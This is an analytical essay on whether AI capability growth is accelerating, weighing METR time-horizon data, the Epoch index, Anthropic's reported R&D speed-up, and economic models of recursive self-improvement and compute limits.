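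Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* converts the index roughly into time horizons, using a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. By this rule, eight points a year is a doubling every seven and a half months, and 14 to 15 points a year is a doubling about every four months. These match METR's older and newer figures well. Some agreement is expected, because the rule comes from models that METR had measured, but the match still suggests that both organisations are measuring the same speed-up.

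### One step up or continuing acceleration

The growth rate of AI capability may have risen once and then stayed at its new level, or it may still be rising.

METR's doubling times of 196, 131 and 89 days cover overlapping periods, so they could keep falling even if progress sped up only once. Suppose the horizon doubled every 210 days until the end of 2023 and every 89 days in 2024 and 2025. The average doubling time would then be 151 days since 2019, 110 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The average falls because each later starting date leaves out more of the slow period.

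The table shows four projections of the horizon from the same recent data. Each starts from Claude Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours in early February 2026. The first column assumes an immediate return to the old doubling time of seven months. The others start with a doubling time of four months, which either stays constant or shrinks with each doubling.

| Date | Seven months | Four months, constant | Each doubling 10% shorter | Each doubling 20% shorter |
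|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | 12 hours | 12 hours | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| December 2026 | 32 hours | 68 hours | 80 hours | 103 hours |
| July 2027 | 65 hours | 228 hours | 457 hours | 4,350 hours |
| End of 2027 | 117 hours | 646 hours | 3,340 hours | no value after October 2027 |

If the doubling time stays constant, the horizon at the end of 2027 is about four months of full-time work. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon is more than a year and a half, and if each takes 20% less, the formula reaches infinity before that date. In December 2026, however, the constant and 10% columns differ by only 17%, while the upper end of the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 is 12 times the lower end.

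There are also very few points to fit. METR's January trend used 11 record-setting models from the enlarged set, and METR has only a lower bound for the strongest model added by May. METR says an exponential fitted its data much better than a hyperbola, but that comparison only covered data up to March 2025, before most of the growth now in dispute.

Estimates for separate years would show a change better than estimates for overlapping periods. In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the doubling time was about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025 up to that point. That looks more gradual than one sudden step. But the estimates since then, at around four months, are only slightly shorter than 135 days (about four and a half months).

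The Epoch index is better evidence here because it draws on many more tests. If each doubling of the time horizon since April 2024 had taken 10% less time than the one before, seven doublings would have roughly doubled the growth rate by September 2026. Epoch's estimates of the growth rate barely changed, going from 15 points a year to 14. Growth between individual models was less even, at about 12 points a year from o1 to GPT-5 and 16 from GPT-5 to Astra. A modest further rise is possible, but so far a single increase in the growth rate fits the industry's best models better than sustained acceleration.

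### A possible second step at Anthropic

The main evidence against a single step is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which draws on internal data that Anthropic let METR examine from August to October. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judges more broadly that progress on well-specified tasks since then was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Almost all of that comparison period came after Epoch's break in April 2024, so this would be a second step.

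METR thinks most of the acceleration came from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. If so, using AI in research could accelerate progress again.

The finding is hard to check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) also reports METR's caveat that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If so, the comparison exaggerates how far the new rate departs from the long-run trend. Naam attributes much of Anthropic's public acceleration to it catching up with the leaders.

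The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Mythos and no other change in pace. Such a jump, like the one in book production after Gutenberg, would not mean a lasting rise in the growth rate. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule out this reading, because including them raises the estimate from 1.7 to 1.9. Anthropic finished training three such models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Three models over a few months are only weak evidence of a lasting change.

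The industry's best score can also start rising faster without any company speeding up. If two developers each improve at a constant rate and the faster one overtakes the slower, the record rises faster from that point on. Such an overtaking would produce a single speed-up in the record.

### Scales and test ceilings

Walsh (2016) points out in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* that whether intelligence grows exponentially depends entirely on the scale used to measure it. The two main measures of AI use different scales, so steady progress is exponential in METR's hours but linear in Epoch's points.

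*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) shows that the scale also matters in practice. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, 30-minute tasks were barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

This unevenness cannot explain the recent speed-up, though. The best models crossed the easy stretch between March 2023, when GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 60 minutes, with the horizon doubling every 5.7 months. It then doubled every 3.7 months up to November 2025, when Claude Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes. Each of these later doublings was harder, so correcting the scale would make the acceleration larger.

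Walsh's point rules out any claim that AI intelligence itself is growing exponentially or hyperbolically, because intelligence has no natural unit. Claims about a break in the trend are less vulnerable to this objection. A change of scale can straighten any single curve, but it is unlikely to explain why progress on different tests speeds up at about the same time.

Benchmarks scored in percentages have a different problem, because no model can score above 100%. Suppose a model's ability rises by the same amount every year, multiplying its odds of answering correctly by 2.7. Its scores might be 5%, 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88% and 95%. The yearly gains rise from 7 points to 23 and fall back to 7, which could be mistaken for acceleration followed by a slowdown. Epoch's index removes this effect as long as there are always enough tests of the right difficulty. METR had the same problem with its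 enlarged set, which was already nearly saturated in February, according to a progress report (METR, 2026).

### Changing the tasks

New tests solve the problem of ceilings but can change the measured trend. On METR's enlarged set, two early versions of GPT-4 have horizons 35% and 57% lower than on the original tasks, while GPT-5's is 55% higher. The change of tasks alone shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks differ slightly in their mix of difficulty. But progress also speeds up on the original tasks, where the doubling time falls from 196 days since 2019 to 109 since 2024, so the new tasks account for only part of the speed-up.

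The small number of tasks also makes the measurements less reliable. *How to game the METR plot* objects that the original set had only 14 tasks of one to four hours, the range in which the best models improved during 2025. A developer that happened to train on similar tasks could greatly improve its models' measured results. The enlarged set reduces this risk but still has few very long tasks.

The choice of tasks also limits how general the result is. In its analysis of whether capabilities have accelerated, Epoch AI found a speed-up on three measures, all mostly about programming and mathematics. These fields suit reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for correct results, because computers can check the answers automatically. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a test that had not been a focus of such training, but it had only about a year of earlier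 data for that test and could have missed a change.

METR's November update gives similar evidence. METR asked AI systems to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. The systems also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Capability may therefore be growing quickly where success is easy to check and more slowly elsewhere.

### Fifty per cent, eighty per cent and real work

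A system that fails half the time is of little use for many purposes. Naam's version of the METR chart shows an 80% horizon of four hours for Claude Mythos Preview, far below its 50% horizon. But METR finds very similar growth in the two horizons. If the odds of success always halve when tasks double in length, the 80% horizon is always a quarter of the 50% horizon, so the two double together. A stricter standard then delays each level of capability by a fixed time without changing the growth rate.

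Naam argues that this does not hold in real work. He uses data from OpenAI and Google on tasks their staff gave to AI systems. The task length at which the systems succeeded 80% of the time (the 80% horizon) was about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, even after he adjusted OpenAI's figure for ambiguous or impossible requests. The Epoch index implies a horizon 33 times as long for OpenAI. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the METR trend predicts.

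The gap in level is a strong reason not to take benchmark hours literally. The gap in growth is less certain, because OpenAI's success rates on longer tasks rose quickly. According to the ixbt article, its systems completed 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks in March and 46% by the autumn, while the share for four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. The odds of success rose by factors of about 2.9 and 3.6, respectively. In March, the odds on the longer tasks were half those on the shorter ones. If doubling the task length consistently halves the odds, the task length that the systems could complete at a given success rate doubled between one and a half and two times in around seven months, which is close to METR's pace.

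OpenAI warns that staff may have changed which tasks they give AI systems as the systems improved. The figures understate progress if staff now assign harder work, and overstate it if staff have learned to avoid tasks that AI does badly. For now, the evidence from real work suggests that the range of tasks AI systems can sometimes do is growing fast, while the range they can do reliably is growing more slowly.

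### A forecast that progress would peak in 2024

*Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?* (Jin, Ni and colleagues, 2025) predicted a slowdown by fitting a series of overlapping logistic curves to the yearly running total of well-known AI systems from 1950 to 2023. The model has three waves, growing fastest around 1957, 1993 and 2024. It implies that the current wave will fade between 2035 and 2040 unless a theoretical breakthrough starts another. Counts of AI papers gave similar dates.

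The model fits very well, with an R² of 0.9996 compared with 0.945 for a simple exponential. But it has ten adjustable parameters, and the data end before the current wave reaches its midpoint, so that wave's ceiling is very uncertain. METR gives the same reason for not fitting a logistic curve to its own series.

Later results do not support a peak in capability. Progress on the Epoch index sped up in 2024, the year Jin and colleagues expected it to be fastest, and had not slowed by September 2026. It is too early to judge the forecast for the number of systems, because under the published formula the number added per year would be only about 8% below its peak by late 2026. It would fall to 30% of the peak in 2035.

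Counts of notable systems are a poor guide to capability, because developers could release fewer systems, each much better than the last, or publish thousands of papers that improve nothing. Walsh's argument from diminishing returns is more relevant. If each generation of AI improves by half as much as the one before, the total gain is limited, even over infinitely many generations. That could still happen, but neither METR nor Epoch has seen yearly gains shrink.

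### Computing power, algorithms and money

AI capability could grow exponentially simply because the resources used to develop it do. Epoch estimates that the computing power used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, doubling roughly every five months. As with chips, steady growth in capability may depend on rapidly rising effort.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that better algorithms halved the computing power language models needed for a given result about every eight months, a gain of 2.8 times a year. The confidence interval is wide, from five to 14 months. Multiplying this gain by the yearly growth in computing power gives a 14-fold yearly rise in effective compute, the computing power that the old algorithms would have needed for the same results.

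While horizons were doubling every seven months, they grew about 3.3-fold a year and effective compute grew 14-fold. A tenfold increase in effective compute therefore made horizons almost three times as long. If that relationship is stable, capability accelerates only when the growth rate of effective compute rises.

The speed-up around 2024 may have occurred simply because developers began to spend much more on reinforcement learning for reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. If this training rises from 1% to 50% of a developer's computing power, the computing power it uses grows 50-fold on top of any growth in the total. Such a rise can happen only once, because afterwards reinforcement learning can grow little faster than the total. Progress may then return to its earlier pace. Greenblatt found that even large increases in this kind of training had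 not produced any very large jumps by August 2025.

Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, has also been growing faster: 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Part of this acceleration comes from Anthropic's rising share of the total. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so total growth speeds up as Anthropic's share rises, even if neither company's growth rate changes. For example, if one company earns 9 and grows 3.5-fold a year while another earns 1 and grows tenfold, their total grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, but it can never grow more than tenfold a year.

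Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that rising spending and other inputs explain much of the recent acceleration in capability. METR is confident that Anthropic's speed-up did not come from a faster increase in training compute. These findings are compatible because companies also spend on staff, experiments and running the AI systems that help their researchers.

### If compute growth slowed

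The computing power used in training runs cannot grow fivefold a year for long. Five years of such growth would multiply it by 3,125. Even if the performance of AI chips per dollar doubled every two and a half years, the cost of a run would rise from $1 billion to almost $800 billion over that period. METR saw no significant bottleneck at Anthropic for the next 12 months, but it was not confident in that judgement.

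A slowdown in compute growth would matter more if it also slowed algorithmic progress, which it could, because researchers need computing power to test ideas. The table starts from a four-month doubling time and uses the growth rates above. In one column, algorithms keep improving at the same pace regardless of compute growth, while in the other their rate of improvement falls in proportion to compute growth.

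| Yearly growth in training compute | Horizon doubles every (algorithms unaffected) | Horizon doubles every (algorithms slow too) |
|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 4 months | 4 months |
| 2.5-fold | 5.4 months | 7 months |
| 1.5-fold | 7.3 months | 16 months |
| None | 10 months | no growth |

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker argue for the more pessimistic column in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. In their model, horizons depend on training compute and algorithms, and algorithmic progress itself depends on investment in compute. Since compute and horizons both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, they derive that horizon growth must be proportional to compute growth. When they apply the model to OpenAI's projections of its future compute, AI systems in one case reach an 80% horizon of one month about seven years later than they would if the trend simply continued.

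Their model rules out by assumption the possibility that AI systems could improve algorithms quickly enough to make up for scarce computing power.

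## AI systems that do AI research

Whether AI systems could improve algorithms fast enough to make up for scarce computing power depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion leaves this out. If each improvement takes far more work than the last, progress will slow even if AI systems work without tiring.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, examines what would happen if AI systems took over all research on AI software while the number of chips stayed fixed. Software here means everything except the hardware, including training methods, model designs and data. Its quality doubles when the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, or researchers who achieve twice as much.

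### How the returns to research decide the outcome

Forethought supposes that one AI researcher writes one paper a month and that two papers are enough to double efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two researchers. If the second doubling takes six papers and the third takes 18, the second lasts three months and the third lasts four and a half. Progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling. If the second doubling takes only three papers, it lasts a month and a half. If the number of papers needed keeps growing by half, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before, and the whole infinite series ends after eight months.

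The general version uses a single number, r, which is how many times software doubles in quality each time cumulative research input (all the research on it so far) doubles. The effect of r on the pace of progress follows in four steps.

1. If one doubling of research brings r doublings of software, one doubling of software takes 1/r doublings of research. Cumulative research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r).
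2. Each doubling of software therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. With r = 1, for example, cumulative research goes from 100 to 200 to 400, so the new research needed rises from 100 to 200.
3. Because AI systems do the research, doubling the software also doubles the amount of research they do in a month.
4. Twice the speed halves the time, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the one before.

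This factor is 0.89 for r = 1.2 and 1.35 for r = 0.7. The table assumes that the first doubling takes one month.

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for 5 doublings (32-fold gain) | Time for 10 doublings (1,024-fold gain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 31 months | 85 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 10 months | 4.5 years |
| 1 | 1.00 | 5 months | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 4 months | 6.3 months |
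| 2 | 0.71 | 2.8 months | 3.3 months |

When AI does the research, the exponent φ in the growth formula used for population and output is 1 − 1/r. With a fixed number of human researchers, it would be −1/r, which is always negative. Replacing people with AI adds 1 to the exponent because the researchers then improve along with the software.

The derivation assumes that AI does all the research, that r stays constant, and that twice as many AI researchers get twice as much done. In practice, researchers working at the same time often duplicate one another's results. The derivation also treats progress as continuous, but training a new model can take months.

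Full automation could cause a burst of progress even if r is below 1. Forethought estimates that AI software now doubles in efficiency about every six months, and guesses that full automation would cut this to a month or two. One reason is that the chips used to train a leading model can then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it. But the first systems able to do all the research might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought, in which case ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts.

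### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before AI takes over research by comparing how fast software improved with how fast human research effort grew. Forethought relies mainly on Epoch AI's estimates for particular fields.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (data needed) | 1.6 |
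| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Image recognition is the most relevant field in the table, but its estimate ranges from 0.8 to 2.4 (5th to 95th percentile). Epoch measured research effort in that field by counting researchers, and it measured the cost of training a system, whereas the derivation requires the cost of running one. The figure for algorithms in general is cruder, because it is a median improvement of 28% a year divided by the roughly 7% yearly growth in American programming jobs and computer science degrees.

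Forethought then adjusts for gains that these studies miss. Improvements made after the main training run multiply the gains from better training, which could raise r by up to a factor of two. New capabilities could raise it by up to another factor of two, giving a range of about 1 to 4. Because all the estimates come from periods when computing power was growing quickly, Forethought lowers the range to about 0.5 to 2 for a world with a fixed number of chips.

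That range includes both acceleration and slowdown. The tenth doubling in the table would finish after 85 years at the lower end and in under four months at the upper end. The adjustments are also mostly judgements, and they are large compared with the gap between 1.4 and 1, so the estimates can't show whether progress would speed up or slow down.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, get a value of 1 using a different method. They take algorithms to improve threefold each year, and divide that growth rate by the growth rate of research input. Their measure of input includes both staff and computing power for experiments, and they assume that the total also triples each year. They stress how uncertain these figures are.

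Other technologies give little guidance on whether to expect an r above or below 1. Figures from Bloom and his colleagues imply an r of about 5 for chip density but about 1/3 for the whole American economy.

### Growth when machines can do every job

In practice, the number of chips would grow rather than stay fixed as in Forethought's thought experiment, because better AI earns money that pays for more of them. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones worked out when automation by AI would make growth accelerate. Machines that could replace workers and researchers would restore Kremer's loop between population and ideas, which broke when birth rates fell.

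When machines can do everything, including building more machines, this loop accelerates at any r above zero, even if ideas get harder to find very quickly. Suppose machines do all the work and their number doubles every ten years. If technology doubles, each machine produces twice as much, so their number doubles every five years. If r is only 0.5, cumulative research must quadruple for technology to double. The machines supply roughly that much research once their number has quadrupled, which takes at most 20 years the first time, ten the second and five the third. With a fixed number of chips, progress at the same r would slow down.

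The result depends heavily on everything being automated. Aghion and his co-authors show that essential tasks that still need people can hold back growth, however productive the rest of the economy becomes. Farming, for example, improved so much that it shrank to a small part of rich economies, so further improvements there now add little to total output.

Tom Davidson applied the theory in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy. He defined explosive growth as world output growing by more than 30% a year, which would double it about every two and a half years. He considered this plausible by 2100 but far from certain. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed nine counterarguments, including regulation, physical bottlenecks and slow automation, in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023). They put the odds of explosive growth by the end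 of the century at about even and thought high confidence was unwarranted.

The economy-wide loop has barely started. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine out of ten of whom said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. The loop is already running within AI companies, because better models bring in revenue and investment that pay for more chips.

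### Scarce computing power and slow tasks

AI systems that do research need chips to run experiments as well as to run themselves. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's computing power for research and development in 2024, and final training runs used 10%. If computing power drove much of past software progress, estimates of r that count researchers as the only input are too high.

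Suppose that each year the number of researchers doubled, computing power for experiments quadrupled and software efficiency doubled. If only researchers count as research effort, then r, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of effort, is 1. If researchers and computing power matter equally, effort grew about 2.8-fold a year and r is 0.67. In that case, if computing power stayed fixed, doubling the number of AI systems doing research would raise effort by only 41%, and each doubling of software efficiency would take twice as long as the last.

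Forethought replies that better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. In the example, if the computing power needed per experiment halves whenever software doubles, each doubling takes 41% longer than the last instead of 100% longer, so progress slows less but still doesn't accelerate. AI researchers could also choose experiments more carefully, catch bugs beforehand or learn more from small experiments. OpenAI, for instance, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power.

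However, small experiments may be less informative about new algorithms. A study cited by Cunningham and colleagues finds that better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for early training by a factor of 2.5 a year for the largest models but only 1.5 for small ones. Some algorithms may therefore be of little use until developers have enough computing power for larger training runs. Alternatively, researchers may have looked for algorithms that suit large runs because they expected computing power to keep growing, and would look for others if it stopped growing. An experiment that gave research teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and computing power would settle this, but nobody has run one.

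The tasks that AI has not sped up limit how fast research can go at any given time. If AI makes 90% of research work instantaneous and the other 10% takes as long as before, research becomes ten times as fast. If the slow part shrinks to 1%, the limit rises to 100 times. Acceleration can therefore continue only if AI keeps taking over the remaining work.

The same applies to the parts of an AI system. Cunningham and colleagues describe two necessary processes, only one of which AI can improve. If each accounts for half the cost, making one free only halves the total. They call the result a "growth spurt" because progress speeds up until the other process makes up most of the cost. Some parts also have little room for improvement. For example, code that uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

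Training time is harder to reduce, because a large run can occupy a data centre for months. Developers could use some of their software gains to shorten it. In Forethought's example, a developer with a 30-fold gain in training efficiency could train at ten times the scale in a third of the time. If every run is shorter than the last, training time delays the acceleration but doesn't prevent it. However, any gain used to shorten training can't also be used to make the model more capable.

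### Harder ideas, physical limits and Thorstad's critique

The philosopher David Thorstad makes the broadest case against runaway self-improvement in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He argues that the hypothesis requires growth to accelerate for a long time, an extraordinary claim for which its defenders haven't provided strong enough evidence. He also argues that good ideas get harder to find, one slow component can hold back the rest, and physical resources are limited. He points out that steady gains in chess, Go and protein folding have required exponentially growing amounts of computing power.

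The philosopher David Chalmers argues that a machine more intelligent than its designers could design one more intelligent still, and so on. His argument requires that each gain in intelligence brings at least a proportional gain in the ability to design intelligent machines. Thorstad objects that Chalmers gives little reason to believe that it does.

The criticism works against the claim that an intelligence explosion follows from logic alone. It is weaker against the argument from r, which already accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Research can get much harder without stopping acceleration, as long as each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the last. The evidence from chess has a similar weakness. Even if every doubling of computing power adds the same number of rating points, chess ratings don't measure how much more research a system does with each extra point, which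 is what matters for AI research.

Physical limits will eventually end any acceleration. Forethought accepts that r must fall to zero as software approaches the best that a given set of chips can run. But it sees no reason for this limit to lie just above human ability, and it expects that training the first fully automated researchers will take far more computation than a person's brain performs while they grow up. This suggests that software would still have plenty of room to improve. However, returns can diminish long before a limit is close, so r might not stay above 1 for most of that improvement.

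### What AI added to AI research in 2026

AI companies have published many figures on how much AI helps them, but few measure the speed of research. Anthropic claimed that its model Claude wrote 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. Cunningham and colleagues report another figure from Anthropic, whose engineers merged about eight times as many lines per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But if writing code used to take a third of a researcher's time, automating all of it would make the researcher only 50% more productive. AI may also write more lines of code than a person would for the same task.

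Judgement is probably harder to automate than coding. Anthropic compared human and AI decisions about what to do next in a research project. Claude Mythos Preview's decisions were better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for 2025 Claude models. In September, the company reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

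AI did less well in an outside test, in which Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, 2026). The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to establish a success rate, but they suggest that in mid-2026 AI could carry out a research project but not reliably reach sound or interesting conclusions.

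The largest productivity figures come from staff surveys, which are also the weakest evidence. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. According to The Indian Express, this was double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR called the polls very weak evidence because staff put little effort into their answers and individual gains don't necessarily speed up the whole company. METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's February risk report for relying on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions.

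Large gains in individual speed can also produce only modest gains for the company. If people's own work takes up 55% of a project's time and waiting for experiments takes up the rest, making people 12 times as fast only doubles the project's speed.

Anthropic's estimates of its overall pace rose quickly. In September 2026 it found no sustained twofold acceleration that it could attribute to AI. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic estimated a speed-up of 1.5 times or more in the document it published with Claude Opus 5.5 that month. By November, METR had independently estimated a speed-up of 1.9 times on Anthropic's benchmark index and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the increase. If so, Anthropic would have sped up only about 1.2 times without AI's help.

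METR has better evidence that progress at Anthropic sped up than that AI caused the speed-up. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about 15 interviews. Different ways of analysing the benchmark data gave speed-ups between 1.1 and 2.9 times, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR thinks causes other than AI played a large part in the speed-up in late 2025. Its estimate of the share due to AI rests on judgement as well as on data that Anthropic redacted. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* adds that METR's team partly disagreed about the findings.

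Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, notes that the report appeared while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. He describes the report as commissioned by Anthropic. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions by saying that revealing what drives the speed-up would help other developers go faster (quoted in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). That is a reasonable motive, but the redactions prevent outsiders from checking the most important claim.

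Researchers at Anthropic told METR in interviews that most of the gain from AI comes from assisting people, and only a small part from projects that AI carries out alone. McCandlish also interprets METR's findings to mean that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model by itself. Forethought's derivation, in which AI does all the research, therefore doesn't yet describe any company.

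The personal blog therandomarchivist reports, in *2027*, that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in October that AI was already speeding up Google's training and release of models. The same blog reports that on 17 November OpenAI rated a new model, Astra 6.2, "High" for AI self-improvement. Neither statement includes a measured growth rate.

### Whether the feedback sustains itself yet

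AI can double a company's rate of progress without starting a runaway process. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a mathematical model to distinguish these cases. Anything that makes researchers more productive speeds up progress, but progress amplifies itself only if the feedback from better AI outweighs the growing difficulty of research. A company could pass that point before anyone noticed an acceleration. Companies also learn from one another, so the industry could pass it even if no single company had.

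Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate whether this has happened. They call acceleration self-sustaining if it would continue without more staff or more chips. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which a doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. If r is 1, the next doubling of efficiency takes twice as much research, so for acceleration to sustain itself, a 4.5-point gain has to double research effort, which is an increase of about 15% per point.

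They compare this threshold with the experience of Anthropic's engineers. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, AI had no clear effect on the engineers' speed. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and engineers have since reported working four times as fast with AI. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well below the threshold. At that rate, each doubling of efficiency would raise research effort by less than half. Without more people or chips, each doubling would take about 35% longer than the last.

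The fourfold figure is probably too high, because it comes from engineers' own estimates and covers only part of research. If the true gain were twofold, that would be about 4% per point. But the threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate in which algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research inputs still tripled, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to around 7%, so the reported gain would exceed it. However, OpenAI says the share of its research computing power that goes to AI coding grew 100-fold in six months, so research inputs may have grown faster than assumed, which would lower r.

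The gain per point is also unlikely to be constant. Cunningham and colleagues note that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. In the latest polls at Anthropic, reported productivity doubled within a few months. That would meet the 15% threshold if the two models were less than 4.5 points apart and if people's impressions were accurate, which is doubtful. Naam found that AI's reliability on real tasks at OpenAI grew far more slowly than benchmarks implied, which is another reason not to assume the threshold is close.

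Research on self-improving systems outside the big companies has had similar results. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026), a survey of the field, finds that AI systems can keep useful changes to themselves and sometimes improve how they make later ones. The studies have not yet established that such improvement reliably accelerates.

Forecasts differ a lot. In August 2025, the median probability that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029 was 20% among experts and 8% among forecasters with strong track records. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. More than 20 people, including Clark, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, wrote in a September paper that tentative extrapolations pointed to AI automating months-long research projects by mid-2028.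 Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates from Anthropic's figures on the research Claude leads and gets nearly full automation by the end of 2027. He assumes the last tasks will be about as easy to automate as the first.

Even a self-sustaining acceleration might be limited to some kinds of work. Cunningham and colleagues think AI could get much better at tasks with quickly checkable results, such as making code run faster, without improving as much at work that requires taste or long experience. Benchmarks would then show rapid acceleration while the economy changed slowly. Progress on the quickly checkable tasks could still spread to other work, for example if AI discovered a method that let models learn from far less data.

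Companies could measure the feedback much better than outsiders. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a randomised trial to measure how much a more capable model raises researchers' productivity. One group might work with the newest model and another with its predecessor. The difference in how much research the two groups completed would replace the engineers' guesses.
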